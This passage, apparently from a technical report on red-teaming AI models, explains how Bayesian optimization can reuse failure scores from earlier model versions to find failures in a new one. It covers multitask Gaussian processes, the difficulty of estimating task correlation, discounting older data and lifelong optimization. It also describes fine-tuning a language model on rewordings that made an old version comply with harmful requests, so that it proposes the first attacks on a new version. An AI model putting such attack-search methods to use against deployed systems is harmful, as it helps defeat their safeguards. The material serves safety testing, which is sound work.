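- The second pair involved tuning four settings of a classifier for handwritten digits, after 50 queries on a smaller set of digits.
- In the other two, they tuned neural networks for house-number photographs (SVHN) and for a small set of object photographs (STL-10), starting from an earlier search on the CIFAR-10 image set.

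In every case, the multitask search found better settings much more quickly than a search from scratch.

Reusing the old task's best settings on the new task worked well for some pairs of tasks and badly for others, and the old optimum was usually not the new one. The red-teaming equivalent is to test the new version only on the old version's worst known failure. The multitask search did better because it could start near the old optimum and then move away from it.

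The results are encouraging, but one source of the gain is riskier to rely on in red-teaming than in tuning. Swersky and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that the gain came partly because bad regions tend to be bad across many tasks, so the search doesn't have to explore them again. In red-teaming, a "bad" region is one where the old version behaved safely, so avoiding it carries the same risk as removing it from the search space. The experiments were also small, with searches of 30 to 50 queries on these four pairs.

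In another experiment, Swersky and colleagues let the search choose which task to query. The main task was fitting a topic model to 200,000 documents, which took 5.8 hours per query on average. The search could also query a 50,000-document version, which took 2.5 hours. It found the best setting in about 6 days, compared with 10 days for a search that used only the full collection. The search chose between tasks by the information gained per hour, because a query on a related task can never give more information than the same query on the task of interest. If the old version of an AI model is no faster or cheaper to query than the new one, testers who want to learn about the new version gain nothing by sending more inputs to the old one.

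Later comparisons have been less favourable to the standard model. *Transfer Learning with Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (Tighineanu, Skubch and colleagues, 2022) compared seven GP transfer models on test functions with one source task. The full multitask GPs did worse than simpler models that also tracked uncertainty in the source, probably because the full models had too many parameters to fit. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues, 2026) used sources that were exact linear copies of the target, which should be the easiest case. On most of the test functions, the standard multitask GP still did worse than a GP with no old data, mainly because it estimated $\rho$ badly.

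### When one correlation is not enough

A reviewer raised a more basic objection in the published NIPS reviews of *Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*. Two objectives may be closely related in one region of the input space and unrelated in another, but the model has a single $\rho$ for the whole space. Swersky and colleagues agreed that this was a limitation and left it for future work.

For red-teaming, the model's biggest weakness may be that it uses a single $\rho$ for both the weak spots that persist between versions and those that disappear. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, for example, Franco found that child safety remained a weak spot while requests for software exploits stopped succeeding.

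Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.9 for half of the pool and 0 for the other half, with the same mean and variance in both. The correlation over the whole pool is 0.45, so the surrogate treats every old score as a query of the new version with noise variance 3.9. Where $\rho$ is 0.9, the correct noise variance is 0.23, so the surrogate wastes most of the information in the old scores. Where $\rho$ is 0, the old scores are worthless but still pull the predictions towards failures that no longer exist. The posterior variance is wrong in both halves, which also distorts the choice of the next query.

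Testers could fit a separate $\rho$ for each category of harm, but each one would need its own co-located queries. They could also use a more general multitask GP, such as the one Tighineanu and colleagues start from, which adds two terms with different kernels and task matrices. It could represent an update that preserves broad patterns of failure but changes the fine detail. However, it has more parameters and still doesn't let the correlation vary between regions.

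Some evidence suggests that one correlation per pair of tasks can work well for prediction. Bonilla and colleagues predicted how much different sequences of code transformations would speed up 11 computer programs, using between 16 and 128 measured sequences per program out of 88,214. On one program, the multitask GP reduced the average error by a factor of up to six compared with learning that program alone. It was clearly better on average across all the programs, although it made predictions worse for one of them.

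### The cost of fitting all the scores together

A multitask GP has to include the scores from every version, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of scores. For $t$ campaigns of $n$ queries each, the time grows as $t^3n^3$. Two full campaigns of 20,000 queries each, the size that Lee and colleagues ran, would contain 40,000 scores. Fitting them would take about 64,000 times as much computation as fitting the 1,000-score subset that Lee and colleagues used, and the testers would have to repeat the fit as new scores came in.

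If the testers instead keep 1,000 scores from each campaign, the joint fit takes only eight times as much computation as fitting a single subset, which is feasible for one update. With ten past versions and the new one, it would take about 1,300 times as much. Methods such as Lifelong Bayesian Optimization exist partly to handle such long series. The choice of subset also matters more than before, because a subset that covers the pool evenly may leave out most of the old failures, which are the scores testers most want to transfer.

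### Other ways to use the old scores

Bai and colleagues group the GP-based alternatives by whether they change the kernel, the prior, the scale of the scores or the way separate surrogates are combined. Other alternatives use neural networks. The table compares the main methods for $t$ campaigns of $n$ queries.

| Method | Assumption about the versions | Growth in fitting cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask GP | One kernel, and one $\rho$ for all inputs | $t^3n^3$ |
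| Old posterior as prior | The new objective is the old one plus a correction | about $n^3$ for each new campaign |
| Ranking-weighted ensemble | A useful old surrogate puts the new scores in the right order | $tn^3$ |
| Shared neural features | The same features of an input matter on every version | $tn$ |
| Quantile transform | The order of the inputs stays the same, but the scale may change | depends on the model fitted afterwards |
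| Task descriptors | Versions with similar descriptions have similar failures | $tn^3$ |

**The old posterior as a prior.** The simplest version of this method replaces the constant $\mu_0(x)$ with the old surrogate's predictions, so the new GP only has to learn the difference between the two versions. Before the first new query, it predicts a score of 0.3 for A, the same as on the old version, whereas a multitask GP would already have moved that prediction towards the mean. If the old prediction is wrong for the new version, new scores have to correct it.

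This version ignores how uncertain the old surrogate was. A campaign of 20,000 queries covers only 2% of a pool of a million inputs, and the old predictions for much of the rest may be little more than guesses. Tighineanu and colleagues describe a better version that adds the old posterior covariance to the new kernel,

$$k_{\text{new}}(x,x') = k_T(x,x') + \mathrm{Cov}\big(f_S(x), f_S(x') \mid \text{old scores}\big),$$

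where $f_S$ is the source objective and $k_T$ is the kernel for the correction. The new surrogate then starts out more uncertain in places that the old campaign didn't explore. It was competitive with the more expensive joint models in their tests. On a tuning problem with ten source tasks, it reached the same accuracy about twice as fast as a search without old data. The best joint model was more than three times as fast. When there was enough source data to pin down the old function almost exactly, all the transfer methods performed about equally well.

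**Ensembles weighted by ranking.** Feurer, Letham and Bakshy (2018), in *Scalable Meta-Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, keep the old surrogates separate and never estimate $\rho$. One of the uses they had in mind was tuning a production model again after its code or data had changed, which is close to the red-teaming problem. Their prediction is a weighted sum,

$$\bar\mu(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x), \qquad \bar\sigma^2(x) = \sum_i w_i^2\,\sigma_i^2(x),$$

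over the old surrogates and a new one fitted to the target alone.

To set the weights, the method takes many random draws from each surrogate's posterior and counts how many pairs of inputs queried on the target each draw puts in the wrong order. The weight $w_i$ is the share of draws in which surrogate $i$ gets the fewest pairs wrong. The new surrogate would look too accurate on scores it was fitted to, so the method leaves out one score at a time when testing it. The method also discards any old surrogate that does much worse than the new one. Otherwise, a large collection of useless surrogates could gain weight by luck. With five target scores, a random ordering has a 1 in 120 chance of being correct, but the chance that at least one of 200 random orderings is correct is over 80%.

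Ranking is a sensible test when the goal is to find high scores, but it works poorly with pass/fail scores. If the starting queries on the new version produce no failures, every pair is a tie, and every old surrogate gets the same number of pairs wrong, however accurate it is. Graded scores avoid these ties, although most pairs will still compare one safe answer with another. The weights also apply to the whole input space, so the ensemble, like a single $\rho$, has difficulty when an update fixes one category and leaves another unchanged.

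**Shared neural features.** Perrone, Jenatton and colleagues, in *Scalable Hyperparameter Transfer Learning*, train one neural network on the scores from all tasks. The network turns each input into 50 features, and each task has its own linear model that predicts scores from them:

$$f_t(x) = w_t \cdot \phi(x).$$

The weights $w_t$ are independent between tasks. Old scores therefore help determine which features matter, but not which feature values lead to failure on the new version. In this respect, the method resembles reusing the old kernel settings. Testers need to query the new version before the method can rank any inputs.

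The network's computing time grows only linearly with the number of scores, so it could use all 20,000 from a campaign. In one test, Perrone and colleagues used ten scores from each of 29 related functions to speed up the search on a thirtieth. A red team with one old version has far more scores but only one earlier function, so the network might learn features specific to that version. Perrone and colleagues acknowledge that such models give less realistic uncertainty estimates far from the tested inputs, a drawback for a search that uses uncertainty to decide where to explore.

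*A quantile-based approach for hyperparameter transfer learning* uses a **quantile transform**, which ranks each score among the scores for the same task and converts the rank to a value on a standard normal scale. A score higher than 97.5% of the others becomes 1.96, whatever its original value. Testers can then fit one model to the transformed scores of both versions, even if a new classifier grades answers on a different scale.

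Red-teamers don't choose their queries at random, which can distort comparisons of scores between versions. Failures were far more common in Lee and colleagues' editing campaigns than among random queries, so an average score from such a campaign could rank near the top of a random sample. If testers match the campaign's quantiles to those of 50 random queries on the new version, they will pair severe failures on one version with harmless answers on the other. Standardising each campaign's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, as Feurer and colleagues do, causes a similar distortion. Testers can reduce it by fitting the transformation to the random starting queries in both campaigns, but those samples are small.

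The surrogate can also take a description of the task, called a task descriptor, as an input. Iwata and Otsuka (2019), in *Efficient Transfer Bayesian Optimization with Auxiliary Information*, use neural networks to compute a GP's mean and kernel from both the input and the description. In one experiment, they looked for the best way to route pedestrians to a stadium in Tokyo, and described each task by the number of people making each of three journeys. Such a surrogate can adjust its predictions to a new task before the first query on that task. An AI developer might describe a version by its size, its standing instructions and the kinds of safety training it received.

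Iwata and Otsuka had 100 source tasks, but a red team may have records for only two or three versions, too few to learn how a change in safety training affects the failure map. A poor description can also make predictions worse. On one of the programs that Bonilla and colleagues studied, a GP based on descriptors predicted less accurately than a model trained on that program alone when there were 64 or 128 measurements.

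The descriptors in that comparison were the program's measured speed-ups on eight fixed transformation sequences, not facts about how the program was built. *Kernel Multi-task Learning using Task-specific Features* (2007) had used descriptors on the same kind of compiler problem. Red-teamers could similarly describe each version by its scores on a small, fixed set of prompts. This would take a few queries per update, but the scores would reflect how the model behaves, which a list of changes to its training may not.

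## Carrying a surrogate through a long series of versions

A red team testing the eleventh version of a model has ten old campaigns to draw on, but that is a lot for a multitask GP to fit jointly, and computing power soon becomes a limit. In *Large Language Model as Meta-Surrogate for Offline Data-Driven Many-Task Optimization*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025) planned experiments on 50 tasks with 1,000 scores each. A joint GP would have needed a covariance matrix with 2.5 billion entries, so they cut the experiments to 500 scores per task and used fewer tasks.

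A multitask GP also has a separate $\rho$ for every pair of versions, so going from two versions to eleven raises the number of correlations from one to 55, and 45 of those are between old versions. A score from ten updates ago is usually a worse guide to the new version than a score from the last update, so the team needs a way to decide how much to trust each old campaign without estimating dozens of correlations.

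### Discounting old versions by age

The simplest answer is to assume that old scores lose their relevance at a constant rate. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, describe an objective that changes a little at every step:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = r\,f_{\text{old}}(x) + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;g(x).$$

Here $g$ is a new, independent draw from the same GP, and $r$ is the correlation between one version and the next. The square root keeps the variance of the scores constant. Two versions $j$ updates apart have a correlation of $r^j$, so $r$ alone replaces all 55 correlations. Bogunovic and colleagues express $r$ as a rate of change, $\epsilon = 1-r^2$.

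If the correlation is 0.9 per update, $\epsilon$ is 0.19, and about 0.73 of the correlation remains after three updates. The table converts this into the equivalent noise variance from the previous section, on a scale where the scores themselves have a variance of 1.

| Updates since the old campaign | $\rho$, at 0.9 per update | Equivalent noise | $\rho$, at 0.7 per update | Equivalent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
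| 1 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 7.2 | 0.03 | 1,250 |

Campaigns from several versions back are still worth keeping at 0.9 per update. At 0.7, data older than two or three updates is nearly useless, so the team can keep the dataset from growing too large by discarding most of it.

Replay makes old scores redundant even sooner. If the team replayed all of version 1's inputs on version 2, and the answers had no noise, version 1's scores would add nothing to the predictions for version 3. A team that replays everything at each update would then need only the latest campaign.

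Bogunovic and colleagues compared this discounting with a search that treats all data as current and one that starts from scratch at regular intervals. In one test, each method picked one of 46 temperature sensors every ten minutes, with the goal of finding the hottest. The search that treated all data as current did well at first, but stale data gradually made it barely better than choosing at random. Restarting worked better, and discounting worked best.

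They also tested the search with the wrong $\epsilon$. Performance worsened only slowly as they overestimated the rate of change. A slight underestimate did no harm, but beyond a certain point the losses rose quickly, and assuming no change at all gave the worst result in the range they tried. A red team that is unsure how much an update changed should therefore lean towards forgetting old results. This evidence is indirect, because the objective in these experiments changed after every query, while a model version stays the same throughout a campaign.

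In red-teaming, each update would be one time step. A developer needs only two versions to make a first estimate of $\epsilon$ and can refine it with every later update, so this method needs less data than any other in this section. But it assumes that the model changes at a steady rate, and Bogunovic and colleagues say that sudden changes might need to be handled explicitly. A small edit to the standing instructions and a complete retraining would each count as one step, even if the retraining changed the model much more. The developer could count the retraining as several steps, but would have to guess how many.

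The discount is also the same for every input, so it has the same problem as a single $\rho$ when an update fixes one category of harm and leaves another unchanged. Bardou and Thiran (2025), in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization Without a Metronome*, leave to future work models in which some regions change faster than others.

### Resetting and deleting

A sudden change may call for dropping all the old data. The method in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2022) keeps its data until new observations differ too much from its predictions, and then resets. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) explains that this method doesn't need to estimate a rate of change. A red team could send a few dozen queries to the new version and discard the old scores if the surrogate's predictions were badly wrong. This would suit a complete retraining. But if the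 developer had fixed only one category of harm, the reset would also discard accurate scores for the others.

Bardou, Thiran and Ranieri (2024), in *This Too Shall Pass*, delete scores one at a time instead, starting with the least influential. They measure a score's influence by how much deleting it would change predictions for the present and future, relative to deleting everything. This method had the lowest average loss on 10 of 12 benchmarks. Smooth discounting came second overall, well behind. The event-triggered method did slightly worse than a search that ignored time, and Bardou et al. link its poor results to having to estimate the kernel settings during the search.

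That ranking is unlikely to hold for red-teaming. In these benchmarks the objective keeps changing while the computer fits the surrogate, so a large dataset slows the search and gives the objective more time to change. Bardou and Thiran separately consider the case where a query takes far longer than the fit. Keeping all the data is then practical, and most of the methods they tested performed about equally well. Red-teaming an agent is close to this case, and the version under test does not change during the fit.

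Deletion could still help the team choose a subset. Lee and colleagues fitted their GP to 1,000 scores spread evenly over the inputs, without regard to how old or informative each score was. A rule based on influence would tend to keep an old score unless a later campaign had tested something similar. The calculation starts from a GP fitted to all the scores, so the team would have to delete scores as it went along instead of waiting until it had 20,000.

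### Lifelong Bayesian Optimization

An earlier version's age is a poor guide to its relevance when a developer undoes a change, or when a new model behaves more like the version before last than the last one. Zhang, Jordon and colleagues (2019), in *Lifelong Bayesian Optimization*, try to learn from the scores which earlier tasks a new one resembles. They had hospitals in mind, where someone has to choose a prediction model again each time new patient data arrive.

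Their starting point is the same mixture of hidden functions as in the multitask GP, with a switch added to each one:

$$f_t(x) = \sum_m z_{t,m}\,s_{t,m}\,g_m(x).$$

The weight $s_{t,m}$ says how strongly version $t$ depends on hidden function $g_m$, and the switch $z_{t,m}$ is 1 if the version uses that function and 0 if it doesn't. If $K_m$ is the kernel of $g_m$, the covariance between versions 1 and 2 is

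$$\sum_{m\ \text{used by both}} s_{1,m}\,s_{2,m}\,K_m(x,x').$$

Versions that share no hidden functions are unrelated. Suppose the old version uses $g_1$ and $g_2$ in equal parts, the new one uses $g_1$ and $g_3$, and all three have the same variance. Then $\rho$ is 0.5. In red-teaming, $g_1$ could represent weaknesses that remained after the update, $g_2$ those the developer fixed, and $g_3$ those the update introduced.

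Without some limit, the method could give every version its own functions and share nothing. The limit comes from a prior called the Indian Buffet Process. Its name refers to customers who walk along a buffet, mostly take the dishes that earlier customers liked, and now and then try a new one. Here the customers are versions and the dishes are hidden functions. The probability of using function $m$ is a product of random fractions,

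$$\pi_m = v_1 v_2 \cdots v_m, \qquad v_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, 1),$$

which has an average of $\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}\right)^m$. Zhang, Jordon and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$. The average probabilities are then 0.67 for the first function, 0.44 for the second, 0.30 for the third and only 0.02 for the tenth, so a version is expected to use about two.

They also replace the GPs with neural networks to keep the computation manageable. Each network supplies 50 features to a linear model, as in the method of Perrone and colleagues. Two active networks supply 100 features, so for a campaign of 20,000 queries, the main calculation in each fitting step takes about 200 million operations ($20{,}000 \times 100^2$). An exact GP would need about 8 trillion.

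A computer can't tune an on/off switch by small adjustments. During fitting, the method therefore lets each switch take values between 0 and 1 that are nearly always close to one end, and adjusts the switches together with the network weights. It looks for a good fit to the new scores, but subtracts a penalty for switch settings that the prior considers unlikely. A second penalty keeps reused networks close to what they were before:

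$$\Omega = \sum_m \sum_{u<t} z_{t,m}\,z_{u,m}\,\lVert W_{t,m}-W_{u,m}\rVert^2,$$

where $W_{t,m}$ stands for the weights that produce network $m$'s features in campaign $t$. The penalty applies only to networks that both versions use. If the old networks can fit the new scores with small changes, the method keeps them. If they can't, it switches on an unused network alongside them. That network has no earlier weights to stay close to, so it is free to learn whatever the others missed.

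An old campaign affects the predictions only through this second penalty. The fit uses scores from the new version alone, and the linear model on top of the features starts afresh each time. Whatever correlation the covariance formula allows, in practice the method can't rank the candidates before the team has queried the new version. The shared network of Perrone and colleagues has the same limitation. In return, the method doesn't carry over predictions of failures that have since been patched.

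The penalty also counts the oldest campaign as much as the latest. If ten earlier versions used a network, it pulls the network's weights towards the average of all ten.

### What the experiments on Lifelong Bayesian Optimization found

The first test used the Branin function, a standard test function with two inputs and six parameters. Zhang, Jordon and colleagues made five sequences of five functions each by adding random constants to the parameters. The standard deviation of the constants was 0.01 in the first sequence, then 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. A standard deviation of 1 is a drastic change, because two of the original parameters are only about 0.13 and 0.04. Every search started with five random queries, and the main comparison covered the first 50.

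The two plain GPs, a single-task one that used no old data and a multitask one, found the minimum of the Branin function in fewer queries than any of the neural networks. Branin is smooth, and a GP assumes smoothness from the start, while a network has to learn it from the scores.

Which network performed best depended on how similar the functions were. Perrone and colleagues' method uses one network for all the functions, and Zhang, Jordon and colleagues tried it with 50 and with 100 units per layer. The smaller network learned faster on the similar sequences, where one set of features worked for every function. It did worse than the larger one on the dissimilar sequences, because features learned from earlier functions fitted the new one badly and there were too few new scores to correct them. A team would have to know the correlation between functions in advance to choose the right size.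 Lifelong Bayesian Optimization roughly matched the smaller network on the similar sequences and outperformed both on the dissimilar ones. In one example, the first two functions shared two networks, and the third needed a new one.

The second test used American organ-transplant records for three groups: patients waiting for a heart, patients who had received a heart and patients who had received lungs. Each query involved training one of four types of model, with up to three settings for each type, to predict survival over three years, and then measuring the model's accuracy. Each sequence had five datasets covering successive periods, such as 1985–88 and 1986–89. After 50 queries, Lifelong Bayesian Optimization had found better models than every competitor, including both kinds of GP, for all three groups and every amount of overlap between the periods.

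Failure scores over sentence embeddings are probably rougher than the Branin function, so the second test is more relevant. But the periods in that test often shared most of their patients, which made many of the tasks similar, and two versions of an AI model may not be. The goal in both tests was also to find a single best setting, while red-teamers usually want to find many different failures.

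There is also little evidence about what happens over a long series. Zhang, Jordon and colleagues kept their sequences to five tasks because the multitask methods they were comparing against needed too much computation on longer ones. They ran their own method through 15 yearly datasets, and its computing time grew only in proportion to the number of tasks, but they didn't measure the quality of the search in that run.

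For a red team, a task would be one model version and its campaign. Many developers could supply five tasks. The experiments allowed up to 200 queries per task, so five campaigns would need up to 1,000 agent runs, which would cost about $1,840 at the average price per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid. A developer with only two or three releases could also count internal test versions, but each would need its own campaign.

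### Queries that serve later versions

All these methods make the best of whatever the old campaigns happened to record. A team that expects many more versions could instead choose some of today's queries for what they will teach it about later ones. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization With Across-Task Transferable Max-Value Entropy Search*, do this by adding a term to the acquisition function:

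$$\text{value}(x) = \frac{I(f^*;\,y_x) + \beta\, I(\theta;\,y_x)}{\text{cost}}.$$

The first term is the information that a query's result $y_x$ is expected to give about the current task's best score, $f^*$. The second is the information it is expected to give about $\theta$, the kernel settings that all tasks share. The method carries forward five or ten plausible versions of $\theta$ from each task to the next, and the second term is largest for inputs where those versions lead to different predictions. The cost matters when queries can be run at several levels of accuracy. A red team might use this to choose between an automated judge and a human reviewer.

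The tasks share only the kernel settings $\theta$. Once these are fixed, the model treats each objective as an independent draw, so $\rho$ between versions is 0 and their order is irrelevant. In red-teaming, the method would learn how failures cluster but not where they are. It therefore suits the cautious approach of reusing only the pool and the kernel settings.

The benefit takes time to appear. On synthetic functions, the extra term made results slightly worse on the first tasks and better after the second. By the tenth task, the remaining error was a third of what it was when the method carried the kernel settings forward but ignored future tasks in choosing queries. On a more realistic problem, setting the transmission power of mobile-phone base stations, the extra term helped only after 12 tasks. By the 40th, the gain was about 7% over ignoring future tasks and 23% over using no old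 data.

With a new version every three months, 12 tasks would take three years. Counting every small update as a version would shorten the wait, but each update would then need its own campaign. The early loss is also a problem for safety testing, because the team would use queries to benefit future versions while failures remained in the one about to be released. If that tradeoff is acceptable at all, $\beta$ should start small. In the experiments, its best value was 0 when there were only one or two tasks, and rose as the series grew longer.

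### Starting points from a language model

In *Large Scale Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Maus and colleagues (2025) use old tasks to produce better starting points and leave the surrogate unchanged. They first solve a batch of tasks with ordinary Bayesian optimization, then fine-tune a language model, GPT-4o mini, on pairs of a task description and one of the best solutions found. Given the description of a new task, the model proposes solutions, and Bayesian optimization starts from those. They add the best solutions from this search to the training data for the next round of fine-tuning.

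One set of tasks was to find fast ways to execute database queries, and another was to modify small proteins so that they kill bacteria. There were about 2,000 tasks in total, according to the abstract. For each held-out database query, the researchers took the fastest of 50 proposals, and they then added up the running times. The total was 88 seconds for a model trained on 50 tasks, 78 for one trained on 1,138, and 64 for the one trained on the most, 1,426. The main competitor, a GP with a shared neural network, stopped improving after about 20 tasks. A developer with five versions would not reach that point, so the plateau is no reason to avoid GPs.

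Zeng and colleagues tested replacing some of the older solutions with the same number of newer ones instead of keeping both. This made almost no difference with 50 proposals per query, but with one proposal the total time rose from 160 to 194 seconds, so the older data were still useful. However, the old solutions in this experiment were just worse than the new ones, whereas an old attack may not work at all after a model update.

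If each version counts as a task, no developer has enough tasks for the method. The method also needs text that distinguishes one task from another. A database query fully defines its task, but release notes don't show which prompts will make a model fail. Zhang, Gong and colleagues train a language model to act as the surrogate and predict scores from a task description and an input. Their approach has the same problem, because the language model would need training data from many versions to learn to infer a version's failures from its description.

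There are more tasks to learn from if each harmful request counts as a task and the wording that got the old version to comply counts as its solution. Franco's list alone has 7,826 requests. The language model would learn which kinds of rewording worked for which kinds of request, and would propose the first attacks on the new version. The safer the old version was, the fewer successful attacks there are to learn from. About 430 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, if each of Franco's two large-scale attacks counts as one attempt per request.

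Such a model learns only from successful attacks, not from inputs the old version handled safely, and it doesn't estimate its own uncertainty. If the developer has trained the new version to resist those same rewordings, the proposals will all fail. The team would notice quickly and lose at most the starting queries. The harm to the new surrogate could last longer, because its first scores would all come from one small part of the input space. Drawing some of the starting queries at random would be safer.

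## Why the correlation is hard to estimate from a small budget

The calculations so far treated the task correlation $\rho$ as known. In practice, testers have to estimate it from their scores, and early in a campaign only a few of those come from the new version. Hvarfner and colleagues studied how well the standard multitask GP estimates $\rho$, using sources that were exact linear copies of the target.

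### A test that the standard model should pass

They took five standard test functions with three to six inputs and built each source by stretching and shifting the target:

$$g(x) = a\,f(x) + b, \qquad a>0,$$

plus a little noise. The true $\rho$ is therefore 1, as it would be after an update that made every answer safer by the same amount.

Each source supplied 12 scores. The search on the target began with four to seven queries, depending on the function, and then made 30 more. Each method ran 99 times and was compared with a GP that used only the target's scores.

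On the two Hartmann functions, where transfer should have been easiest, the standard multitask GP did worse than the target-only GP, which ignores the old data. Versions with the corrections described below roughly matched the target-only GP there, even with data from a perfect copy of the target, but did worse on the harder Ackley and Levy functions. Each source had only twelve scores, and a red team would usually have thousands, but a larger archive doesn't solve the main problem, as the rest of this section explains.

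### When a shift in the scores looks like a lower correlation

Many transfer methods standardise each task's scores, which means estimating their average and standard deviation. With $N$ random scores, the estimated average is typically off by $1/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation by a fraction $1/\sqrt{2N}$ of its true value. For 12 scores, the errors are 0.29 standard deviations in the average and 20% in the standard deviation.

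Hvarfner and colleagues argue that the error in the scale carries over into $\rho$ at the same rate. Their proof doesn't fully support this, because a wrong scale multiplies the covariance and the standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels when the two are divided to give $\rho$. An error in the average does not cancel. Suppose the source's standardised scores are all too high by $\delta$, while the model assumes that both tasks average zero. The best-fitting correlation between two identical tasks is then roughly

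$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}},$$

which is 0.96 for the typical error with 12 scores and 0.89 with four.

The error is much larger if the model uses a single mean for both versions. Suppose an update lowers every score by one standard deviation and changes nothing else, and the testers have the same number of scores from each version. The average scores of the two versions then lie half a standard deviation above and below the common mean, and the same calculation gives a correlation of $(1-0.25)/(1+0.25) = 0.6$. A uniform safety improvement would therefore look like a substantial change in which inputs fail.

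The first remedy is to give each version its own mean and scale and fit them together with $\rho$ and the kernel. The GP can then represent two explanations separately, that the new version is safer everywhere or that it fails on different inputs. This adds parameters but no information, so the fit may still favor the wrong explanation when the new version has few scores, as it does in red-teaming. The average of 50 random queries to the new version is still off by about 0.14 standard deviations, however many scores the old campaign left.

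The experiments support this remedy better than they support the theory behind it. The theory concerns errors from standardising each task separately, but the standard model in the experiments standardised all the scores together and used one mean. The more successful versions both standardised each task separately and fitted a mean and scale for each. The comparison therefore shows that separate means and scales help, but not how much harm comes from standardising on 12 scores.

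### How precisely paired queries can measure the correlation

Suppose now that the means and scales are exactly right. The most direct way to learn $\rho$ is through co-located queries, which give a pair of scores for the same input. For $N$ pairs, Hvarfner and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho) \ge \frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{N(1+\rho^2)},$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the estimate. This is a Cramér–Rao bound, a limit that no unbiased estimate can beat. It assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that $\rho$ is the only unknown.

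With $\rho=0.5$ and 20 pairs, the numerator is $0.75^2 = 0.5625$ and the denominator is $20 \times 1.25 = 25$. The variance is therefore at least 0.0225, and the standard error at least 0.15. If the testers must also estimate the means and scales from those pairs, the usual approximation for the variance is $(1-\rho^2)^2/N$, which raises the standard error to about 0.17. The table gives the lowest possible standard error in other cases.

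| True $\rho$ | 8 pairs | 20 pairs | 50 pairs | 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A high correlation is easier to measure because the pairs lie close to a straight line. Twenty pairs are enough to distinguish a $\rho$ of 0.9 from 0, but not enough to reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.3.

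If the true correlation is 0.5, about 95% of estimates from 20 pairs will fall between 0.2 and 0.8, and the two ends of that range would lead to very different decisions. At $\rho=0.8$, an old score is as informative as a query to the new version with noise variance 0.56. At $\rho=0.2$, the equivalent noise variance is 24, and the score is nearly worthless. For input D in the running example, the predicted chance of failure on the new version would be 52% at $\rho=0.8$ and 17% at $\rho=0.2$. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 180 pairs.

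These figures assume that a model always gets the same score on the same prompt. If scores have variance 1 and each one carries noise with variance $\tau^2$, the information from one pair, for inputs unrelated to each other, is

$$I(\rho) = \frac{u(1+u\rho^2)}{(1-u\rho^2)^2}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{(1+\tau^2)^2},$$

and the smallest possible variance is $1/(N\,I(\rho))$. With $\tau^2=0.5$ and $\rho=0.5$, the standard error from 20 pairs is at least 0.28. It would take 71 pairs to get it back to 0.15.

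Pass/fail scores make the correlation even harder to estimate. If 0.8% of inputs failed on the old version, 20 inputs picked at random will include no old failure 85% of the time. The old scores in the sample are then all the same, so the correlation can't be calculated.

Using ranks instead of scores doesn't avoid the limit either. According to Hvarfner and colleagues, estimating $\rho$ from ranks gives about 10% more variance than estimating it from scores. The ranking-weighted ensemble of Feurer and colleagues never computes $\rho$, but it relies on the same few target scores to assess whether an old surrogate is useful.

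A bigger archive of old scores doesn't help estimate the correlation, because the number of pairs can't exceed the number of queries to the new version. A red team with 20,000 old scores and 20 new ones has at most 20 pairs.

### Estimating the correlation from different inputs

If the testers send only new inputs to the new version, the GP has to estimate $\rho$ by comparing scores for different inputs. The correlation between the old version's score on $x$ and the new version's score on $x'$ is $\rho\,k(x,x')$, with the kernel scaled so that identical inputs have a similarity of 1. The less similar the inputs are, the weaker this correlation is and the harder it is to estimate $\rho$. Applying the same bound to $\rho\,k(x,x')$ gives the following results for a true $\rho$ of 0.5, if the pairs are unrelated to one another.

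| Similarity of the two inputs | Correlation of their scores | Standard error of $\rho$ from 20 pairs | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same input) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 147 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.2 | about 4,400 |

Since $\rho$ has to lie between −1 and 1, a standard error of 2.2 means that the pairs reveal almost nothing.

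Inputs tend to be far apart when there are many dimensions, because every dimension adds to the distance. Under the squared exponential kernel from the first section, with a length-scale of 0.5, two random points at a typical distance in a unit square have a similarity of about 0.5. In a 20-dimensional unit cube, the similarity is about 0.001, and sentence embeddings have far more dimensions than that.

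The GP can compensate with longer length-scales, which make distant inputs count as similar. But if scores are noisy, inputs that are similar to one another also partly repeat the same information. Hvarfner and colleagues express this as a cap on the number of pairs that effectively count:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \le \min\left\{N,\ \left(\frac{\text{width of the input space}}{\ell}\right)^{d}\right\},$$

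for $d$ dimensions and length-scale $\ell$. If a one-dimensional space is three length-scales wide, only about three pairs count, however many the testers collect. The cap grows quickly with $d$, so in a space with many dimensions the distance between inputs is usually the bigger problem.

The cap doesn't apply to noise-free scores if the inputs are paired. For $N$ such inputs, Bonilla and colleagues show that the fitted task matrix is

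$$\hat B = \frac{1}{N}\,Y^{\top}K^{-1}Y,$$

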